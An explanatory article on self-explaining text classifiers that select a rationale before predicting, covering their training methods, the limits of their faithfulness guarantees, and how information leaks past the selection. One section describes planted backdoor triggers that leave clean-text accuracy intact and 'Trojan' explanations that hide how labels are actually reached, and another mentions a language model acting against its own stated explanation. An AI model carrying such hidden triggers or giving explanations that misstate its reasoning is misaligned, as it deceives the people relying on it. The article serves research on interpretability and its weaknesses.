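# Self-explaining models that extract rationales: what their faithfulness guarantees cover, and how trojans get through

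## What is a self-explaining model that extracts a rationale?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a product review or a subject heading for a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and when a label looks wrong, a person can learn little about the reason from the network's inner workings. A self-explaining model that extracts a rationale is a classifier that selects a few words or sentences from the text and computes the label from that selection alone. It shows the user the selection, called the rationale, as the basis of the label. Researchers also call these systems select-then-predict models.

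### One review, step by step

Take a ten-word beer review, *Pours a lovely ruby red, but the smell is faint*, and a model whose task is to judge whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. The first part of the model, the selector, reads the whole review and marks every word with a one (keep) or a zero (drop). If training has gone well, the result looks like this:

| Input | Pours | a | lovely | ruby | red | but | the | smell | is | faint |
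|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rationale | | | lovely | ruby | red | | | | | |

The second part, the predictor, receives *lovely ruby red* and outputs "positive". The user sees that label and the review with those three words highlighted. The predictor never received the complaint about the smell, so the complaint could have affected the label only by influencing which words the selector kept. Much of the trouble with these models comes from this influence on the selector.

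The input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a sequence of n tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. The selector s turns it into a mask h = s(x), a list of n zeros and ones. The rationale is h⊙x, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which keeps the tokens marked one and replaces the rest with blanks. The predictor p then outputs the label p(h⊙x), so the whole model computes p(s(x)⊙x). The blanks keep their places in this form, so the predictor can receive the positions of the selected words along with the words. Some models work the same way but select whole sentences instead of tokens, with one mask entry per sentence.

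This notation is nearly the same as that of Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, but vocabulary varies between papers. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the selector a generator and write the rationale as Z = M⊙X. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" to "rationale", arguing that "rationalization" credits the model with a human-like intent that it may not have.

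### Where the idea came from

The design goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They were concerned with fields such as medicine, where a prediction can drive a treatment decision and someone has to be able to check what the prediction is based on. Most explanations at the time were post-hoc, meaning that a developer took a finished classifier that wasn't designed to explain itself and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. The simpler model could be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, or, in a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, a small model that imitates the classifier only near one input. Post-hoc explanations can be wrong about how the classifier produced a label, because the simpler model is a different computation.

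Many neural networks use attention, which computes a weight for each word as they process a text. Colouring the words by weight can give a misleading explanation of the network's output, as Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. By the time the network applies the weights, its internal representation of each word may already contain information from any other word in the text. A heavy weight on "ruby" could therefore reflect "lovely", "faint", or the whole sentence.

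Lei and colleagues built the explanation into the model. They required a rationale to be short and coherent, so that a person can read it, and sufficient, meaning that the predictor should reach nearly the same output from the rationale as from the full text. In their example, a review gives a beer five stars for its look and four for its smell, and a model that predicts the five stars should extract the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". No human marks the right phrases for the model during training. The part that selects the rationale and the predictor learn together from the reviews and their star ratings, under a penalty for long or scattered selections.

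They tested the rationales on about a thousand beer reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence discussed, and measured the share of selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect. For appearance, the share was 96%, compared with 81% for an attention model and 38% for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here used single words and word pairs. All three selected around 13% of the text. The new model's lead over attention was smaller for smell (95% against 88%), and its score for palate was only 80%. On a second task, finding similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum, rationales containing about 12% of the words did slightly better than the full question bodies, with a mean average precision of 54.6% against 53.0%.

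The forum result bears on sufficiency, because little was lost when most of the text was thrown away. The beer result bears on whether the model selects text from where a person would look. Neither shows how the predictor gets from the selected words to the label. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) warns that although the classifier receives only the rationale, the selector and the classifier may still communicate through it in ways no reader would notice. The design has remained in use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) keeps the generator and the predictor and combines them with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

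### Extracted rationales and written explanations

An extracted rationale consists entirely of words from the input, whereas a free-text explanation, which some papers call abstractive, can use any words. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, shows both kinds for the same pair of sentences. In the first sentence, a white race dog runs on the track, and in the second, a white race dog runs around his yard. The pair is labeled "contradiction". A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but the reader has to work out why they conflict. The free-text explanation gives the reason: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

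Free-text rationales are easier to read than extracted ones, and they can state facts that the input leaves out. This matters most in reasoning tasks. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) found that pipelines that explain first and then predict work less well on these tasks than on tasks where the answer is in a passage of the text. The usual alternative is a single model that produces the label and the explanation together.

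In the beer example, the predictor's entire input is *lovely ruby red*. A chatbot that answers a question and adds a paragraph on why has no such bottleneck, so nothing in its design makes the answer depend on that paragraph. The paragraph may still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which other models had to predict how a language model would behave on altered questions, with and without its explanation. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The experiment also found bad failures. In a driving dilemma, one model chose to swerve after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, which contradicted the explanation it had given. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, report that training can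 make explanations of this kind more faithful, across three classification tasks. How to measure the improvement is in dispute, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests of faithfulness do not suit explanations of this kind.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. These definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many authors do not clearly distinguish the two, and that most do not say which one they are considering.

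The beer review can illustrate the difference between a faithful rationale and a plausible one. Suppose the selector passes on only the full stop at the end, and the predictor outputs "positive" because full stops appeared mostly in the rationales of positive reviews during training. The full stop is a faithful rationale by the field's usual definition, since it was the only text the predictor received, but no reader would find it convincing. Now suppose an ordinary classifier reads the whole review and outputs "positive" because of the word "Pours", which is common in favourable reviews. A separate program, trained on human examples of good explanations, then highlights *lovely ruby red*. That explanation is plausible but false, because the classifier relied on "Pours".

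Liu and colleagues trained a model of the standard design on beer reviews. In one case they print, it correctly labelled the beer's appearance as positive and gave a full stop (".") as its whole rationale. They picked the case for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A plausible but false explanation is more dangerous than an absurd one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An absurd explanation would at least make the judge suspicious. They also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable at all, so they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

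Human judgement cannot do this checking. Overlap with the words that annotators marked measures plausibility. It is often reported as gold-rationale F1, a score that combines the share of the model's selection that annotators also marked with the share of the annotators' selection that the model found. The 96% for beer appearance also measured plausibility. Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

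Jain and colleagues separated the two properties in a study where people did the predictor's job. Three annotators labeled each of 100 test items per task, seeing only the rationale. On film reviews, they were right 92% of the time with continuous passages from FRESH, the team's own select-then-predict method, compared with 99% for passages that humans had marked and 84% for random passages. On a harder task, judging whether an answer to a question about a text is true, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH passages, 65% with random passages, and 57% with passages from the older 2016 design. With 100 items, a gap of eight points could be chance, so the result doesn't show that the older model's rationales were worse than random ones. But there is no sign that they were better, even though they were faithful by the accepted standard. On the film reviews, people also found the older model's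 passages easier to read than the human-marked ones, but got fewer labels right from them.

### What people do with a rationale

Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for a rationale. A person disputing a decision, for example in a legal setting, can argue that the model ignored something important or that the words it selected do not support the outcome. A developer can use the rationale to find which part of the model caused an error. If a model calls the ruby beer's appearance negative and shows *smell is faint*, the selector chose the wrong text. If it shows *lovely ruby red*, the predictor misjudged the right text, which needs a different repair. A person who does not know the right answer can use the rationale to decide how far to trust the model's advice, and a rationale full of punctuation and filler words would be a reason for caution.

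In each case the person assumes that the label came from the meaning of the selected words. If the selector had in effect already determined the label from words it did not pass on, the dispute would be about the wrong text and the developer would fix the wrong part. The person seeking advice would be the least protected, because they have no independent view of the answer to weigh against a convincing phrase.

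### Two meanings of "trojan"

Researchers use "trojan" for two different things in work on these models. A Trojan explanation, Jacovi and Goldberg's term, carries information in a way its reader would not expect. For example, a selector might keep words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, so that the predictor can label a review by the position of the words and ignore the words themselves. Such a code can develop without anyone planting it, because training rewards correct labels and the code produces them. A planted trojan, or backdoor, is one that an attacker creates during training by tying a chosen trigger, such as a word or phrase, to a chosen label. *Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who develops the model and publishes it for others to download. On text without the trigger, the model's accuracy and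 its overlap with human-marked rationales can both stay close to normal, so a user who tests it on ordinary text would notice nothing wrong. A Trojan explanation misleads readers about how the model labels ordinary text, while a planted trojan means that good results on ordinary text are no evidence of how the model will label text an attacker has prepared. A model can have either problem without the other, since one that no attacker has touched can still signal by position, and one that does rely on the words it displays can still have a trigger among them.

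## How are the selector and the predictor trained?

Without human-marked rationales to copy, the selector can learn only from how its selections affect the predictor's errors. This indirect training signal causes most of the difficulty in training these models.

### What training minimises

For one text x with correct label y, the usual objective is a cost that depends on the mask h:

cost(h) = loss(p(h⊙x), y) + λ₁ Σ hᵢ + λ₂ Σ |hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁|

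The loss measures how far the predictor's output is from the correct label. Lei and colleagues used squared error because their labels were star ratings. Models that choose between categories normally use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gives the correct label. The sum after λ₁ counts the selected tokens, and the sum after λ₂ counts the breaks, where the mask changes from zero to one or back. The developer chooses the two weights.

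Two masks over eight tokens show how the penalties work, with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05:

| Mask | Tokens selected | Breaks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00110000 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 01010100 | 3 | 6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

The scattered mask has the lower total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.3. Real weights are much smaller. On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. Selecting 13% of an average review of about 145 words means keeping about 19 words, which adds a length penalty of nearly 0.006 at the middle setting, before any penalty for breaks. The squared error of their full-text network was about 0.009, so the length penalty was large enough to matter.

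Without the penalties, the selector could keep the whole text and the model would become an ordinary classifier, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. But an empty mask has no penalty, so penalty weights that are too high can push the model towards selecting nothing. Jain and colleagues found that two older models, the 2016 design and the one by Bastings and colleagues, both tended to drift towards selecting everything or nothing. Newer versions of the objective replace the token count with the distance from a target share. In the form Liu and colleagues use, the length penalty is λ₁ times the absolute difference between the share of tokens selected and a target s. If s is 25%, the mask 00110000 has no length penalty and an empty mask has a penalty of 0.25λ₁.

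### Why a yes-or-no selection blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the loss to change smoothly with the parameters.

A typical selector gives each token a probability, and the program then draws a one to keep it or a zero to drop it. Suppose "ruby" has a probability of 0.600 and the draw is a one. If a small change in the parameters raised the probability to 0.601, the same draw would still be a one. The predictor would receive the same words and the loss would not change, so the gradient is zero. At the rare point where the draw flips, the loss jumps and has no gradient. Ordinary gradient descent can still train the predictor, because the predictor's computation is smooth, but it provides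 no information about how to improve the selector.

One way around this would be to average the cost over every possible mask, because the average does change smoothly with the probabilities. This is manageable for eight tokens, which have 256 possible masks, but not for a 145-word review, which has more than 10⁴³.

### REINFORCE

Lei and colleagues estimated the gradient of that average from a few random masks. The method is called REINFORCE, and Williams published it in 1992 for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Let q(h) be the probability that the selector gives to mask h. The average cost is Σ q(h) cost(h), and its gradient with respect to the selector's parameters is Σ cost(h) ∇q(h). Because ∇q(h) = q(h) ∇log q(h), the sum is itself an average over masks drawn from the selector:

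∇ E[cost(h)] = E[cost(h) ∇log q(h)]

For each training text, the program then does the following:

1. It draws a few masks from the selector's probabilities.
2. It runs the predictor on each extract and computes the cost of each mask.
3. It lowers the log-probability of each drawn mask in proportion to that mask's cost.
4. It updates the predictor by ordinary gradient descent on the same extracts.

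Suppose the program draws both masks in the table above, and the prediction loss is 0.2 for 00110000 and 0.1 for 01010100. The total losses are 0.5 and 0.7, so the program pushes down the probability of the scattered mask, 01010100, harder. Over many draws, masks with lower total losses become more likely.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Each mask is rated by a single number, so if a 19-word extract does badly, that number doesn't show which words caused the problem. Jain and colleagues trained the 2016 design on short film-review sentences five times, changing only the random seed. One version's F1, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. They also had to try 20 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂, and with many of these the model selected either the whole document or nothing.

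### Selections that are almost yes or no

Bastings and colleagues avoided REINFORCE by making the mask depend smoothly on the selector's output. Their selector produces two positive numbers for each token, a and b, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The program draws a random number u, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and then makes three calculations:

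- Draw: k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
- Stretch: v = −0.1 + 1.2k
- Clip: h = min(1, max(0, v))

For a = b = 0.5, three values of u give these results:

| u | k | v | Mask entry h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The original distribution never produces exactly 0 or exactly 1. Stretching it past both ends and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 gives each a nonzero probability, as the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) also explains. In this example, about 16% of draws are exactly 0 and about 21% are exactly 1.

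The randomness now comes from u, which does not depend on the network. For a fixed u, a slight change in a or b moves k and v slightly. When h lies between 0 and 1, the loss also changes slightly, so the program can compute an ordinary gradient. A clipped draw gives the selector no gradient through the predictor, but the length penalty still provides one. The probability that a token gets 0 has an exact formula, so the program can compute the expected number of selected tokens without sampling. The developer can then set a target share of the text, such as 10%, and training adjusts the penalty's weight until the expected share matches.

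The Kumaraswamy model reached 45.8% accuracy on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, using about 40% of the text. A REINFORCE model reached 42.2%, and a classifier given the full text reached 47.4%. On the beer reviews, 89.8% of the words the Kumaraswamy model selected for palate were in sentences about palate, compared with 80.5% for the same paper's reimplementation of the 2016 design. The gains for appearance and smell were much smaller.

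The drawback is that a mask entry can be a fraction. When a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the finished model multiplies the word's numerical representation by an average value instead of fully keeping or dropping the word. Words with a zero are still fully excluded, but a plain highlight doesn't show that some of the selected words were scaled down before they reached the predictor.

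Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues published in 2017, uses the same idea of separating the randomness from the network. For a yes-or-no choice with selection probability π, the formula is

h = σ( [log(π/(1−π)) + log(u/(1−u))] / τ )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the temperature τ controls how sharp the choice is. With π = 0.6 and u = 0.3, h is 0.39 at a temperature of 1 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature gives values close to yes or no but makes the gradients less stable. Many programs therefore round h to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor and use the gradient of the unrounded value to train the selector. The predictor gets a true yes-or-no mask, and the selector learns from a gradient that is only approximately right. Liu and colleagues still used Gumbel-Softmax in 2025, with a separate draw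 for each token.

### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues removed the joint training in their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). FRESH trains an ordinary classifier on the full texts and uses it only to score how important each token is. The scores can come from the classifier's attention weights or from its gradients, which measure how strongly each token affects the output. A simple rule turns the scores into a mask, and a new classifier then learns to predict the labels from the extracts alone.

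Suppose eight tokens have the scores 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.20, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, and the developer wants to keep two. Taking the two highest scores gives the mask 01010000. Taking the adjacent pair with the highest total gives 00011000, which is easier to read but leaves out the top-scoring token. The developer can use such masks directly or train a separate extractor to reproduce them. In the experiments, a trained extractor did not improve the results by itself, but it let the team add some human-marked rationales to the training data, which helped a little on medical abstracts and not at all on a question-answering task.

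The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the classifier that produced them, because a new classifier makes the final prediction and receives only the extract. This restriction also made the 2016 design attractive, and the method keeps it without needing REINFORCE or penalty weights. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't readily explain why a particular passage was selected or how the final classifier uses it.

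"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" compares FRESH with the two jointly trained methods on five tasks, rebuilding all the models on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, or close variants of it. The table gives average F1 scores for the better-scoring version of each method.

| Task and share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
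|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics (AG News), 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Medical abstracts (Evidence Inference), 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews (Movies), 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC), 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH scored higher on every task except news topics, and its scores usually varied less between runs. The comparison may be unfair to the Kumaraswamy model. To save computing resources, the team adjusted only the top two layers of each pretrained network, and they suggest that setting word representations to zero, as the Kumaraswamy model does, may work badly in that arrangement. Bastings and colleagues built and tested the model with recurrent networks, an older kind that processes words in order.

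### Predicting from each sentence separately

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, used another way to avoid hard selection during training. Their model splits a document into sentences and attempts the task once for each sentence, using only that sentence from the document. In a fact-checking task, for example, it pairs the claim with each sentence of a Wikipedia article. It also makes one attempt from the claim alone, in case no evidence is needed. Each attempt produces a label and a confidence score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Training minimises the weighted sum of the attempts' losses.

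If three sentences have losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.5 and equal weights, the total loss is 0.9. If the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.41. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by raising the model's confidence in useful sentences as well as by improving its predictions. The total loss is smooth, so ordinary gradients work. When the model is in use, it outputs the label predicted from the sentence it is most confident in and shows that sentence as the rationale.

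Unlike FRESH, which uses one network to score the text and another to predict, this model uses the same network for both and never reads the document as a whole. Trained without any human-marked rationales, it was right on 90.1% of the fact-checking claims, compared with 90.2% for BERT on the full text. On MultiRC it scored 66.8% to BERT's 67.7%, although human annotators had marked at least two sentences as necessary for every question. The MultiRC result is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 57.2%, and the model both gave the right answer and chose one of the marked sentences in only about 23% of cases.

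The method failed on full film reviews, scoring 60.6% against 90.1%. A reviewer may praise the acting in one sentence and condemn the plot in the next, so a model that looks at single sentences can confidently predict either label, depending on the sentence. Glockner and colleagues conclude that their design does not suit this kind of text, and also blame the small training set and the length of the reviews.

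### Interlocking

Even with better gradients, joint training can get stuck on a poor selection, a problem that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) calls interlocking. The predictor learns only from the text that the selector passes on. If the selector starts by choosing poor text, the predictor becomes good at using that text and stays bad at using anything else. A better selection then produces a higher loss, so training does not move the selector toward it.

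Their example has two sentences, and sentence 1 is the more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training has reached the bottom right corner, with a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes. Both would have to change together to reach the lowest loss, 1. In game theory, this corner is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing alone.

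Changing the selector gradually does not help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. A predictor fitted to sentence 1 has an average loss of 20 − 19π, and one fitted to sentence 2 has an average loss of 2 + 8π. The lower of these two losses rises from 2 at π = 0 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent moves only in directions that lower the loss, so a model that starts near π = 0 stays there.

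Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities if the predictor is always the best possible one for the current selector. A concave function bulges upwards, so its low points are at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice, and even a poor corner can be a low point. In the example, the average loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line in π. Choosing the best predictor at each π gives the minimum of these lines, which is concave.

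Their remedy, A2R, adds another predictor during training. It receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it keeps learning from sentences that the selector rarely picks. Training also narrows the gap between the two predictors, and the finished model keeps only the one that receives the selection. According to *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022), A2R does not guarantee that it prevents interlocking, and it has an extra setting to tune. In a comparison with BERT that Liu and colleagues reprint from an earlier paper, A2R raised gold-rationale F1 on beer appearance from 20.0 to 25.9. The gains for smell and palate were each under three points. These low scores suggest that either A2R removes only part of the interlocking or something else is also wrong with the selections.

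The other training methods differ in how prone they are to interlocking. FRESH cannot interlock, because its extracts are fixed before the final classifier starts to learn, but this also means that nothing the classifier learns can improve the extracts. The sentence-by-sentence model computes a loss for every sentence, which should make interlocking less likely, but its weights can settle on one kind of sentence too early. Glockner and colleagues suspect that this happened in some of their MultiRC runs, where results depended heavily on the random starting point.

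### The cost in accuracy

Hiding most of the text from the predictor usually makes it less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results from several papers, added some of their own, and calculated how much the error rate rose compared with a full-text model of equivalent architecture. On SST with two classes, errors rose by 22.65% for the design of Lei and colleagues and by 90% for FRESH. A 90% rise would take a model from 10 mistakes in 100 to 19. They report no increase for FRESH on MultiRC, though the FRESH paper's own scores of 0.68 and 0.67 would mean a rise of about 3%.

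Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the architectures differ across their table, so the figures do not show which method is better. On SST, for example, the table shows a much smaller loss for the 2016 design (22.65%) than for FRESH (90%), but the 2016 design lost more when Jain and colleagues built both on BERT. Its F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, while the score for FRESH fell only to 0.81. If error is the shortfall from 1, the older design's error rose by 160%, so the 22.65% must come from a different pair of models.

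The length of the extract also matters. SST sentences average 17 words, so a model that keeps 20% has three or four words to use. In full film reviews, 30% of the text is more than 200 words, and FRESH lost only one point on them. Nearly all the fact-checking claims need just one sentence of evidence, and Glockner and colleagues lost almost nothing by selecting one. Much of the performance loss therefore depends on whether the evidence fits into the allowed length, which a different training method cannot change.

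Jacovi and Goldberg think these performance losses are at odds with human behaviour, since people can mark the words behind a decision without getting worse at making it. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, attribute the losses to the predictor not seeing the full input and to the difficulty of training the two parts together. Their method trains an extractor alongside a classifier that reads the full input. This avoids the bottleneck, but it no longer guarantees that the unselected words played no part in the label.

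All these figures describe systems from 2016 to 2020, and the loss of accuracy is harder to see in recent work. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the standard design's accuracy on beer appearance was 79.7% with about 10% of the text, 86.3% with 20% and 84.3% with 30%. Their improved training method reached 82.8%, 87.7% and 85.2%. They used one random seed, so the dip at 30% may be noise. On hotel reviews, the standard design's accuracy was between 96% and 97.5% with about 10% of the text. The tables with these results don't include a full-text classifier, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by selecting text. Liu and colleagues focus instead on overlap with human-marked rationales, because they found that a predictor can reach high accuracy even when the selected text has nothing to do with the label.

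## What does selecting before predicting guarantee?

The usual argument for these models is based on their structure, since high accuracy does not make a rationale trustworthy. The predictor receives only the selected tokens, so if the mask stays fixed, changing an unselected token cannot change the prediction.

Suppose two texts x and x′ have the same length and the same token wherever the mask h has a one. Blanking the other tokens removes any differences between the texts, so h⊙x = h⊙x′, and therefore p(h⊙x) = p(h⊙x′). In the beer review, the mask keeps *lovely ruby red*. If someone replaced "faint" with "wonderful" or "revolting" and the mask stayed the same, the predictor would receive the same three words in the same places and would have to give the same output.

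The argument assumes only that the predictor always gives the same output for the same input. People can rely on this without understanding the predictor, and Jain and colleagues stress that it holds for a classifier of any complexity.

The guarantee means that the predictor did not use any unselected word, but it does not establish that any selected word mattered. The predictor might have used "lovely" and ignored "ruby red". A model that selected the whole review would also satisfy the guarantee without ruling out any words, so the guarantee is more informative when the rationale is short.

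### When the selector runs again

The whole model computes p(s(x)⊙x), and its selector s reads all of the text x. If someone changes "faint" to "foul" and runs the whole model again, the selector may now keep *smell is foul*, and the label may change to "negative". A word outside the original rationale would then have changed the label without breaking the guarantee, which applies only when the mask stays fixed. The guarantee covers a change to an unselected word only if the selector produces the same mask for the edited text x′, so that s(x′) = s(x), and nothing in the design ensures that.

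Published statements of the guarantee often omit that it covers only the predictor, once the mask is set. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* credits these models with "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected input is certain not to have contributed to the prediction. This is false of the model as a whole. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) goes further, claiming the design ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification", although some of them may have had no effect. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) are more careful in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, writing that the prediction relies solely on the rationale, but that the rationale may still be an implausible explanation.

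The guarantee also does not cover why the selector kept these words or how the predictor used them. *Hide&Seek* (2026) explains that the mask alone can carry the label to the predictor, regardless of what the selected words mean.

### Cutting the text before encoding it

The guarantee depends on whether the program drops the unselected tokens before or after it encodes the text. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, its encoding, which can contain information from the other tokens. If the program encodes the full text first, the encodings of the selected tokens still contain some of the content of the dropped ones. This mixing of information between tokens also makes attention weights misleading.

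A toy encoder shows the effect. Give "lovely" a score of 2, "faint" −1, "wonderful" 2 and every other word 0. Encode each word as its own score plus a tenth of the sum of the other words' scores. The table shows what the predictor receives for *lovely ruby red*:

| Review ends with | Encode first, then cut | Cut first, then encode |
|---|---|---|
| the smell is faint | 1.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.2, 0.2 |
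| the smell is wonderful | 2.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.0, 0.2, 0.2 |

The highlighted words are the same in both rows. But when the program encodes the review before selecting words, the predictor's input changes with the last word of the review, which the user believes the predictor never received. If e is the encoder and g is the rest of the predictor, the guarantee holds for g(e(h⊙x)) but not for g(h⊙e(x)).

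Real systems do sometimes encode the text before selecting from it. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, built a model for cases at the European Court of Human Rights. It takes the numbered paragraphs that state the facts of a case, predicts which articles of the human rights convention the applicants say a state violated, and shows about 30% of the paragraphs as its rationale. The network encodes each paragraph separately, then two further layers mix information between paragraphs. The selector chooses from these mixed encodings. The predictor receives the mixed encodings of the chosen paragraphs, and these can contain information from the dropped ones. Chalkidis and colleagues concede that the encodings "probably have some information leak".

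The leak limits what a person can learn by reading the selected paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues found no demographic bias in their model's rationales, but they acknowledge that features that reflect such bias may be hidden in the encodings. Blanking the dropped paragraphs before the two mixing layers would close the leak, but those layers would then have to run a second time. Their model, which shares this computation, has 41.9 million parameters, compared with 82.8 million for a version with two separate encoders. The two versions classified about equally well in preliminary tests.

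Cutting first still leaves the predictor some information about the dropped text. If the program replaces each dropped word with a blank or a placeholder token, the predictor can count the placeholders and work out how long the review was and where the selected words stood. If long reviews were mostly negative in training, the predictor could use the length, which no highlight shows. The two texts in the proof must have the same length because inserting an unselected word near the start would move *lovely ruby red* one place to the right, and the predictor could respond to the move. Deleting the dropped words and closing the gaps hides their number and position, but the predictor can still count the selected words.

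### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The structural argument applies only to models that cut the text. For classifiers that read everything and receive a highlight afterwards, researchers need a measurement. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets with human-marked rationales and proposed two scores, both of which use the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicted from the full text:

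- sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the rationale alone
- comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability on the text without the rationale

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction, while comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the rationale should lower the probability. If comprehensiveness is negative, the classifier is more confident without the rationale.

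For methods that give every token an importance score instead of a yes-or-no mask, DeYoung and colleagues score the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. On film reviews, LIME, a 2016 method that imitates a classifier near one input, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Random token rankings had 0.058 and 0.330, so both measures clearly separated LIME from random rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.028, compared with 0.000 for random rankings.

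DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate either score for select-then-predict models. They considered these models "inherently faithful" and reported only how well their rationales agreed with human ones, noting in a footnote that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. Their own results show that this kind of faithfulness can guarantee little. On MultiRC, the design of Lei and colleagues had nearly the same F1 when trained without human-marked rationales (0.648) as with them (0.655). But without them, training degenerated and the model's rationales had no overlap with the human-marked ones, so it was not using the evidence people had marked to choose its answers.

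#### Why the scores are hard to read for these models

Calculating the scores for a select-then-predict model requires deciding what "probability on the full text" means. If it means giving the full text to the predictor, the result may be arbitrary, because a predictor trained on extracts of about 19 words has never processed a 145-word review, or a review with its most relevant phrase cut out. In the worked case, the probability could have fallen from 0.90 to 0.40 because the rationale mattered or because the predictor behaves erratically on unfamiliar input.

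If computing p(x) means running the whole model on the full text, the predictor still receives only the rationale. Both terms in the sufficiency formula are then p(h⊙x), so the score is exactly zero for any selection, even a single full stop. Comprehensiveness is not forced to zero, but it becomes ambiguous, because the selector can choose new words after the rationale is removed. If a reviewer praised a beer's colour twice, removing one compliment may barely change the probability, even though the predictor relied on that compliment the first time. A separate full-text classifier could supply all the probabilities, but the scores would then describe that classifier.

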